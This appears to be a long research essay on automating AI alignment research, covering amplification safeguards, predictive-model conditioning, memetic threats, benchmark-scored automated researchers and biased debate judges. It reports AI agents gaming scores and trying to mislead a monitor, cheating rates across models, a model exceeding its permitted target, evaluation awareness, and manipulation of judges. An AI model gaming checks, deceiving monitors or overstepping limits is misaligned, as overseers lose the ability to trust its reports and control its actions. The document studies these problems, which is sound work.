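Even a very low rate of harmful messages could matter in a large system. If one message in a trillion converted its reader, a tree with 111,111 copies would almost certainly never encounter one, but a system that exchanged 10¹⁵ messages would encounter about a thousand. A converted copy could also start looking for messages that convert others, which would put a manipulator inside the system. The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner has argued that harmful patterns can take hold even without an adversary.

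The historical record is reassuring mainly about texts that turn a reader against his colleagues. It is much less so about ordinary errors, since people often write persuasive but wrong arguments without meaning to. For example, astronomers came to believe in a nonexistent planet inside Mercury's orbit, though nobody was trying to mislead them. Udell's argument therefore applies better to judges who stop cooperating than to judges who make mistakes.

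### A rulebook for the simulated person

Udell's main safeguard is a rulebook that the person follows while developers collect examples of his work. A model trained on those examples should learn to follow the rulebook too. The rules forbid unconstrained machine searches, such as searching every possible model of the world for one that fits certain parameters. They might also require him to decline questions about politics or decision theory, the study of rational choice, including how to respond to threats.

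In Udell's notation, the original tree computes a function from questions to answers, f: Q → A. The restricted tree computes

f′: Q → A\*,

where A\* contains all the same answers plus one more, a statement that the tree can't explore the question safely. Developers don't have to foresee each dangerous text, because the rules can exclude whole subjects. They will also exclude many harmless questions.

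Udell would add limits on how much information copies can send each other, as in low-bandwidth oversight. He would also have a second set of copies read the first set's working notes for signs that one had turned hostile, which would roughly double the computing power needed. Following Christiano, he expects such defences to stay ahead of accidental attacks as the tree grows, because they use the extra computing power deliberately.

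William Saunders suggested a further check in which two AI systems would debate whether a question was too manipulative for a copy to read. One commenter objected that the debaters would win by using whatever means convinced their judge, which was the problem the check was supposed to solve.

Evan Hubinger preferred to filter what the copies see, which would let them keep the skills that depend on reading a whole passage. He also argued that HCH is a group of people, and that if developers can tell them not to run arbitrary programs, there is a strong case that the group will try to do what its users want. Another researcher replied that human society is also a group of people, and it often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do.

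Wei Dai pointed out that anyone can make HCH safe by telling its members to answer only simple arithmetic questions. A claim that HCH is safe therefore means little unless it also specifies how capable HCH is. Hubinger agreed, and thought a group of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unsafe.

### What an imitator has to gain

Rules against searching achieve little if training itself is a search for ways to please the judge. In the imitation version of amplification, training reduces the average difference between the model's answer to a question x and the answer a person would give with the model's help:

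average of ‖M(x) − Amp(M)(x)‖.

An answer that would fool Maria doesn't reduce this difference unless she would have written it herself, but approval training would reward it.

According to Hubinger, perfect imitation would produce a tree of people, while approval training would produce one in which people alternate with models trained to win their approval. Researchers can reason about how a group of people will behave, but they don't know what answers would win the most approval. Maria could write her own answer first and then score the model's answer by how close it came to hers, which would in theory turn approval back into imitation. Hubinger doubted that this would work, because she would still have to read the model's answer, which might affect her score.

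*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares several safety methods that use a helper, such as a simulated judge, to train or check a main system. For each method, FAR.AI subjectively estimates how able the main system would be to exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so.

| Method | Ability to exploit helper | Incentive to exploit helper | Risk |
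|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, including debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In amplification by imitation, the copies may know their own weaknesses well enough to exploit them, but they have a reason to avoid asking one another questions that would make them fail. If a harmful question does get through, the response could spread through the rest of the tree.

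The low ratings for incentive apply only while developers keep to imitation, and FAR.AI expects imitation alone to reach only roughly human performance. According to Dai, Christiano saw a serious problem with amplification by imitation once the group became too capable for the model to imitate. Another participant in that discussion worried that many problems could be solved only by searching, somewhere in the process, for the answer people would approve of most, which would bring back the original danger.

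Some researchers think approval training is less risky than the table suggests. If developers keep collecting new human ratings during training, people can mark down each trick as it appears. This works for tricks that people recognise, but the readers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues often failed to recognise them.

### Asking for research from a safer world

Developers might also get a model to predict what human researchers would write in a world without hostile AI. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the text that would appear in its training data. On this view, the model uses the prompt as evidence to infer what kind of world would contain that text, then predicts what would come next.

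For example, developers could give the model news reports of a disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories, followed by the title page of an alignment paper written some years later. The model would have to predict what researchers had worked out while nobody could build a more powerful AI.

The main difficulty is that the model may predict text written by an AI. When asked who wrote an article it had just produced about AI, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named an AI writer, because its training data included enough AI-written articles. Asking for better work makes this more likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game probably had human players in 1990 but almost certainly had a computer playing by 2022. If the model treats the paper as the work of a hostile AI, it will produce its best guess at what that AI would write to manipulate the reader. That text could be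 dangerous even if the model is no more intelligent than a person.

A calculation shows how quickly the problem grows. Let p be the probability the model gives to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and assume that such an AI would fake whatever document the developers ask about. Let q be the probability that the document would exist if there were no such AI. The probability that the AI wrote it is then

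p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose p is one in 1,000. The probability of a hostile author is then about 1% if q is one in ten, 50% if q is one in 1,000, and 99% if q is one in 100,000. For a full solution to alignment appearing next year, q might well be around one in 100,000.

The imaginary disaster makes it less likely that someone will build a hostile AI later, but it can't rule out one that already exists. It also lowers q, because the disaster is unlikely. Training only on older text would lower p. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained this way, which would have no reason to suspect an AI author but would also know nothing about computers. A later cut-off would help with that but still leave out recent research. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude now leads suggests how often recent work may have an AI author.

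Developers could try to remove all AI-written text from the training data instead. If they missed some, the model would learn that such text sometimes gets through. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wanted.

Research loops make the problem worse. Hubinger and colleagues warn against giving a model its own results as input, since a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. In the example, if three rounds of results each had a one in ten chance of appearing, q would be one in 1,000 and the probability of a hostile author would rise from 1% to 50%.

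They suggest running many short predictions in parallel without feeding the results back in. But if each run had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a hostile AI, developers could expect about one such prediction in every 1,000 runs. They are also pessimistic about combining their proposal with amplification, because training a model on answers from a tree of its copies leads it to predict AI-written text. They accept that no prompt can safely obtain work beyond what any human society could produce.

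### When someone outside does the searching

Dai's main objection to Udell was that other people or AI systems could run the search that the rulebook forbids. They might find an innocent-looking message that leads some part of the tree to write an adversarial question itself, without any copy breaking the rules.

Udell replied that he had assumed that attackers with AI help would not yet have access to the tree. He meant his safeguards to deal with what copies might come across in their own research.

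Hostile inputs are hard to keep out of a research loop that reads outside material. Developers could restrict the loop to a fixed library, but someone might already have planted a harmful text in it, and the loop could not follow new work.

Experience with other AI systems suggests that a determined attacker would have a good chance of succeeding. In an experiment described by FAR.AI, researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same attack worked against two other Go programs, so an attacker may be able to practise on a similar system. Keeping outsiders from questioning the judges would make trial and error harder, but researchers have also broken systems that they could not test beforehand.

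### What the rules cost

Dai also asked whether people would have to give up on help with moral and social progress if the tree refused political questions. Udell thought they would have to, at least at first. He believes people reason very badly about politics, so he would keep the tree to subjects they are good at and leave politics to later, more powerful AI systems.

He was more worried about decision theory. Researchers may need it to finish solving alignment, and competitors could raise questions about it by making threats or offering deals. He hoped copies would need to avoid only the most dangerous areas, as human researchers have tried to do, but he called this answer inadequate.

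The boundary would be hard to draw in alignment research. Whether copies of a model would cooperate, without communicating, to avoid being monitored is partly a question of decision theory. If a loop excluded that question, the case for the model's safety would have a gap.

The commenter who had objected to screening by debate also doubted that a model would always follow the rules. The model might face a case with stronger reasons for breaking a rule than any in its training examples, and those examples would not determine what it did then. An attacker would have a strong incentive to construct such a case.

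Narrow channels have a similar weakness. Udell found it hard to see how a sentence of six common words could turn a thoughtful researcher against his colleagues. The commenter replied that the opening message only has to prompt the reader to ask a question whose answer continues the manipulation.

Suppose a copy of Maria receives the message "Ask why they dropped one test." She asks, and learns that the test gave an unwelcome result. She then asks who decided to drop it, and each short answer gives her a reason to ask another question. If each message comes from a set of 10⁸ possible messages, four messages can form 10³² different sequences, which is more than the 10³⁰ queries that Christiano felt unsafe about. Limiting the total input each copy sees would prevent this, but it would also make the copies less skilled.

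### Screening an idea without considering it

Any filter has to examine a message before deciding whether to let it through. The message may corrupt a simulated researcher who does this job, and a simpler program may not interpret the message well enough to tell whether it is harmful.

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, discusses this puzzle for values. It calls a value system viral for someone if considering it would make them adopt it permanently more than half the time, and a trap if it is also bad. People who refuse to consider new values may miss better ones, but those who consider everything will eventually fall into a trap. To avoid both problems, people would have to tell good viral value systems from bad ones without considering either. Refusing everything viral would not work,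 because the best value systems will probably be viral too. Similarly, a research loop that blocked every argument its readers found compelling would lose much of its best work.

The memo's main proposal is to let a simulated reader consider the idea and examine what happens inside the reader. This draws on ARC's work on detecting unusual behaviour in neural networks. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a robot arm that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball. Grasping the ball and appearing to grasp it both earn a reward, but a network's internal activity might reveal whether it earned the reward in the usual way.

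A screening system could similarly compare what happens inside a reader when a sound argument convinces it and when a new one does. If the new argument worked by triggering some fault in the reader, the system would flag it before anyone else saw it. The memo describes this as a possibility for simulated human brains. It should be easier in a research loop because the readers are already models, so developers can record everything that happens inside them and delete the exposed copy afterwards.

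One reader of the memo doubted that anyone could specify in advance all the valid ways of coming to hold a value. Another suggested that developers show a convinced copy a strong rebuttal to see whether it could still change its mind. This might catch an argument that made the copy stop listening, but an ordinary mistake can persist even when it is easy to reverse, because nobody knows that it needs a rebuttal.

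The memo also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Someone could prove that an idea had a desirable property while keeping the idea hidden. But both parties would first have to define the property precisely, and few people could do that for a property such as "this experiment supports its conclusion".

Inspecting the reader would probably also miss systematic errors. A reader who always neglects how rare deceptive models are will be reasoning as she usually does when she wrongly concludes that a flagged model is deceptive, so the system will detect nothing unusual.

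Researchers cannot yet even detect when a model has been corrupted by what it reads. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that when a model fails, researchers cannot tell from its internal activity that something has gone wrong. ARC hopes to change this by explaining how networks produce their behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

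## The case for relying on results that can be checked

Splitting up, debating and screening arguments are ways to protect a judge, but developers can also try to settle questions without relying on a judge's opinion. A persuasive write-up may convince every reviewer that a training method works, but it doesn't change how a model trained with that method performs when tested. In the earlier example of repeated review, adding such a test to each round removed nearly all the persuasive but wrong arguments. People who favour this approach want research loops to work, as far as possible, on questions that a proof or an experiment can settle.

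### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics is the clearest case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The program only applies these rules, so an argument's length or confidence does not affect the result. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. This would not work in Lean, which ignores comments. Unless the checking program has a bug, a loop could safely accept proofs from an untrusted author.

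AI systems can now write such proofs for very hard problems. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz notes the announcement of a Lean proof produced with Claude.

Someone still has to decide whether the theorem matches what they want. For example, a company that wants a program to sort lists might accept a proof that the program's output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The theorem should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

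That gap is easy to spot, but a theorem about honesty would be harder to get right. It might state that a model never asserts anything that a probe of its internal activity classifies as false. Lean could confirm the proof, but not that the probe detects what the model believes. A persuasive but wrong argument could still mislead people about whether this is a good definition of honesty, but they would have far less to judge, perhaps a page of definitions instead of a thousand pages of proof.

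### Ten failures and a score

Most alignment research produces no theorem to check, but some of its results can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. All ten already had public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

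| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
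| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In every round, a researcher read a survey of the literature and its colleagues' latest results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A monitor, also based on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The researcher then trained the small model for about half an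 hour, and a separate program scored it. The result went onto a shared leaderboard, where the others could build on it.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

The researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 20%, 40% and 80% of the possible improvement on three benchmarks would score 40%. If it achieved no improvement on the first, it would score zero, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

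For all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a benchmark never mentioned to the automated researchers. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always held in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the researchers optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

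Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the failures. Their ideas covered seven failures. On every one, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and it took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

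The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The hidden benchmark and the audits show that the gains were not all luck, but how far the agents outperformed people is uncertain.

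In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This time Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

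The study's main limitation is that it covers only failures that someone already knows how to measure, and a new or rare failure may have no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, or whether the methods damaged unmeasured abilities. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and the loop would learn from these much more slowly than it did from half-hour experiments.

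### Gaming the score

Some agents tried to persuade a judge even though a score decided which methods won. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8 it tried to mislead the monitor (some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating). One agent planned to use material much like a sycophancy benchmark, and wrote that if it varied the wording enough, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

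None of these attempts to mislead the monitor produced a method that reached the top three. But the same model both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed tricks that its copies also treated as acceptable. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

AI models also graded some of the benchmarks, and those models can have weaknesses of their own. The paper therefore describes the method better when it says that evaluations chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. In the blog version of the study, Chen and colleagues write less cautiously that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides this.

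Other tests show that models differ widely in how often they cheat when they get the chance. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan found in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11% and Grok the highest at 78%.

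Even low cheating rates add up in a large loop. An agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. Opus 5.5's two results show that the measured rate depends heavily on the test.

### Why Jan Leike thinks alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a broader case for measurable research in *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025 he was worried because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying. By the end of the year, Anthropic's newer models did much better in automated audits. Fairly simple training data had almost eliminated one set of problems, harmful behaviour by models working as agents.

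Leike does not think this solves the problem for superintelligence, because people will eventually be unable to understand what such a system is doing. Like Carlsmith, he would first build a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research, then have it work on the harder problem. People should be able to follow its work, since it would work at their level in their own field.

He also argues that researchers have made progress measurable in many areas. One measure is the "performance gap recovered", used to study whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% when it learns from correct answers. If the strong model gets 81% after learning only from the weak model's answers, it has recovered

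(81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 70%

of the gap. An automated researcher can try to raise this number without asking anyone whether its idea sounds good.

Where no such number exists, Leike suggests writing a scoring guide and improving it until it is hard to exploit. Models with poor research judgement could try many ideas, filter the findings, and repeat the most interesting experiments. He adds that researchers spend only a small part of their time on decisions that require such judgement.

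These remedies have limits. Repeating an experiment can show that a result was not luck, but not that the experiment measured the right thing. Filtering findings requires a judge, who may select persuasive mistakes along with good results. A quick decision can also matter a great deal. For example, a team might choose a measure of honesty in an afternoon and then spend a year trying to improve scores on it.

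### What a score leaves open

Bowkis and colleagues base their reply to this kind of plan on Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which almost anyone can do. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

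They think two of these hard-to-supervise tasks are particularly important for deciding whether a new model is safe. One is judging what a measurement shows about the thing people care about. Nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.

OpenAI, for example, tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures are precise, but they don't show why GPT-6 Astra did better. Mowshowitz describes it as already highly aware of being in evaluations, so it may behave better, recognise tests more often, or both.

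Leike has some evidence that this problem is manageable. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became less aware and less misaligned. He therefore thinks this awareness explains only a small part of the recent progress. Researchers still have to judge whether that finding applies to other models, including much more capable ones.

The other task is combining evidence whose errors may be related. In the earlier example, ten papers looked much stronger together than they were because they all relied on one theory. Shared assumptions can be harder to find than that. Suppose three safety tests each wrongly pass a dangerous model half the time, and only four outcomes are possible, all equally likely: all three tests are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Any two tests are then wrong together a quarter of the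 time, just as independent tests would be, so comparing the tests in pairs would reveal nothing unusual. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for independent tests.

Relationships between findings can also change suddenly. Many separate results might assume that a model cannot interfere with its own training, and they would all become unreliable once a new model could. A laboratory could base its decision on a few key papers chosen by an agent. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but the laboratory would have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

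### Judgement inside technical work

Crisp and fuzzy work are hard to separate in practice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create, and how to interpret and present what the model does. Each choice can affect whether the final result is misleading.

A commenter on *Alignment is not solved* made the same objection to Leike, arguing that an agent writing a large program makes dozens of small judgements, including what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. These judgements are spread throughout the workflow, so nobody can collect and check them. The commenter also argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this protection would weaken if closely related models did most of the research.

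Leike agreed that related errors were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice such errors and adjust the models' instructions. He thought most of the small judgements did not matter much, but he called models' performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

Leike may be right about most of the judgements, but that would not make the rest easy to check. If only two of a project's 200 judgements could change its conclusion, a reviewer who did not know which two would have to examine all 200 or guess.

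### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human researchers also misjudge proxies and overlook shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot. The last column of the table covers how much it would help if the AI faithfully imitated a human researcher.

| Reason | How it hides errors | Would faithful imitation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training for approval | Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss | Yes, though judges would still select among the results |
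| Unfamiliar mistakes | Models may go wrong in ways that people do not think to check | Yes, as far as the imitation is accurate |
| More closely related work | Models share weights, data and training methods | Very little, and copying one person could make it worse |
| Volume | A safety assessment may rest on more research than people can review or connect | No |
| Arguments people cannot follow | Solutions for superhuman systems may rely on unfamiliar concepts | Only while the work stays at a human level |

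A mistake can be simple and still be unfamiliar to reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A person would be unlikely to do this, and a reviewer might not think to check the file name. Models may also recognise who wrote a text from clues too subtle for a reviewer to notice.

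Scientists have usually corrected their errors of judgement through trial and error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Trial and error works well where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology.

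If an alignment research loop wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe, the model's developer may learn of the mistake only after deploying it, when it could already have done catastrophic harm. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents must perform hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time. Leike expects a more gradual transition, in which developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. The disagreement depends partly on whether serious mistakes will show up while models are still too weak to do much damage.

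### Choosing between research proposals

Bowkis and colleagues also include steering a body of research among the tasks that are hard to supervise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this task by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The process took about ten minutes per proposal.

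People found the task difficult too. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched that of someone outside their pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% when the researcher was strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built the final test from confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

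The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance, and no other model was clearly better.

Some of the errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

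The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models answered alone while the human judgements came from discussion and careful selection. TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, who may share mistakes. But a simulated researcher has to predict what a particular kind of researcher would think, so low scores suggest that these models would not yet judge research proposals faithfully.

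Models do much better when they can check their ideas by experiment. P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they designed and learned from experiments. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing time as the best human attempts to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The problems were fixed in advance, so the test did not measure whether a model could choose a problem worth solving.

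*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' choices of what to study next with those of the researchers who wrote 19 recent machine-learning papers. Models often consistently preferred a different direction, and several models shared some of these preferences. These differences do not show that the models were wrong, but because models can share preferences, a second model might not provide an independent opinion.

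### Using research that can be checked to improve the rest

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some work mainly aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats. Ordinary experimental science also requires people to interpret results and choose new experiments, but further experiments can test their interpretations, and mathematics can sometimes help. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have to think and argue without ever seeing the answer. He considers humanity's record of evaluating such work fairly weak.

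Much alignment research is experimental, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Companies will want reliable ways to evaluate AI research in fields such as biology, and alignment researchers could use the same methods if they are ready in time. He is more worried about conceptual alignment research, which for him includes overall safety strategies and the original papers on amplification and debate. A persuasive but wrong argument would be most dangerous in conceptual research, because no later experiment would expose the error before people had to act on it.

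Carlsmith proposes automating experimental work first, then using it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work. Automated researchers could run many experiments on debate and other forms of oversight, or study what happens inside models. He is cautiously optimistic that people could automate research at the level of top human researchers this way, without major conceptual advances that they cannot test. But they would still need to judge from the combined evidence whether the automated researchers were safe, which is partly conceptual work.

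Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such judgements on two kinds of problem with known answers: questions that experts can answer reliably but other people cannot, and research problems that were solved after a model's training data ended. Researchers could then give a simulated judge a persuasive but wrong argument about one of these problems and see whether the judge accepts it. However, solved problems may be easier to judge than the ones a loop would face, because researchers were eventually able to solve them.

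## Do simulated judges fail where human judges fail?

Most evidence about persuasive but wrong arguments comes from experiments on people, and it applies to a simulated researcher only if the arguments that fool the person also fool the simulation. If they do, the pessimists are right that simulations inherit human weaknesses, and developers can learn about a simulated judge by testing the person it imitates. If simulations have different weaknesses, tests on people could miss the most dangerous arguments. A panel of people and models might then catch errors that either group would make alone.

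### Slanted arguments in detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts from people and models on the same arguments about four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both systems had the same evidence and spoke three times, first to set out the facts, then to accuse their suspect, and finally to rebut the other side.

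Each story had one plain debate. Liu and colleagues then had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known bias, leaving the other side's speeches unchanged. They slanted the correct side in half of the new debates and the wrong side in the other half. Four stories, four kinds of slant, two sides and two versions of each made 64 slanted debates, or 68 debates including the four plain ones.

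Then 369 people from an online panel each read one debate, but not the story behind it, and decided which side had accused the real culprit. A correct answer earned them an extra 50 cents.

| Slant | What the debater does | Shift towards the slanted side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one opening fact as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
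| Fallacies | Uses faulty reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Adds a second reason with its own supporting facts | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

When the first speaker used the slant, 67% of people chose the first speaker, compared with 50% when the second speaker used it. The overall estimate of 8.6 points is half of this difference, and it measures how far people moved towards the slanted side, whether or not that side was right. Only about 75 people judged each kind of slant, so any one of the four effects could be due to chance.

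In the plain debates, 71% of people chose the first speaker, more than when the first speaker used a slant. So compared with the plain debates, slanting helped the second speaker by about 21 percentage points and didn't help the first. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this may be chance, but the effect of a slant may also depend on whether the speaker using it goes first.

The verbose debaters also gave an extra reason that was relevant, so a judge who found it convincing wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

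Recognising the slant gave people limited protection. About 30% of those who read a slanted debate correctly named the more biased side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but were no better at identifying the culprit. People who knew about the particular bias followed it as often as people who didn't. Suspicion was also unreliable, since 49% of those who read a plain debate thought they noticed bias.

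### What screening by models does to the estimate

Before the human study, Liu and colleagues screened the debates with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model judged both the plain and slanted versions of each debate. A slanted debate passed if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. The researchers regenerated any that failed.

The 8.6-point figure therefore covers only slants that had already worked on at least one model. If people and models share weaknesses, screening removed the weaker slants, and unscreened slants would move people less on average, but if their weaknesses are unrelated, screening made little difference to the human estimate. Screening would also have removed slants that worked only on people, so the study can't show how common those are.

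Some debates may have passed by luck. Suppose a slant has no effect, three models favour each side in the plain debate, and each model has a 10% chance of changing its verdict on any rewritten debate. The chance that at least one model moves towards the slant and none moves away is

(1 − 0.9³) × 0.9³ ≈ 20%.

Such a debate would have a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. This inflates any measure of how far the models moved, but not the human estimate, because people gave fresh verdicts.

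Liu and colleagues planned to test whether people and models judge differently, but dropped the comparison. They explained that it mattered less to the paper because the debates selected with models had moved people in the same direction. This is weak evidence that people and models share weaknesses, since nobody showed people the debates that failed the screening. But the paper lists every model's verdict, which allows a rough comparison.

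| | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Right in all debates | 52% | 53% |
| Right when the culprit's accuser spoke first | 63% | 43% |
| Right when the culprit's accuser spoke second | 41% | 63% |
| Chose the first speaker in plain debates | 71% | 38% |
| Shift towards the slanted side | 8.6 points | 25 points |

People and models were about equally accurate, and barely better than chance, but they did well on different stories. The speaker who accused the real culprit always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two. People may favour the first speaker and models the second, or the two groups may have found different stories hard. Either way, they made different mistakes, though four stories are too few to establish a general pattern.

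Every slanted debate had to move at least one of the six models to pass, which guaranteed a shift of at least 17 points. So the models' larger shift doesn't show that they are easier to sway than human judges.

Liu and colleagues call the six models simulated participants, but the prompt asked each model for its own judgement and did not tell it to act like a person. The study therefore compares people with ordinary AI assistants.

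### Ordinary assistants as judges

An ordinary assistant may have learned some human mistakes from human writing, even though nobody asks it to reproduce them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. Models can be swayed even when a problem has a definite right answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), researchers added persuasive language to wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and all 14 model judges they tested were prone to scoring those solutions too high.

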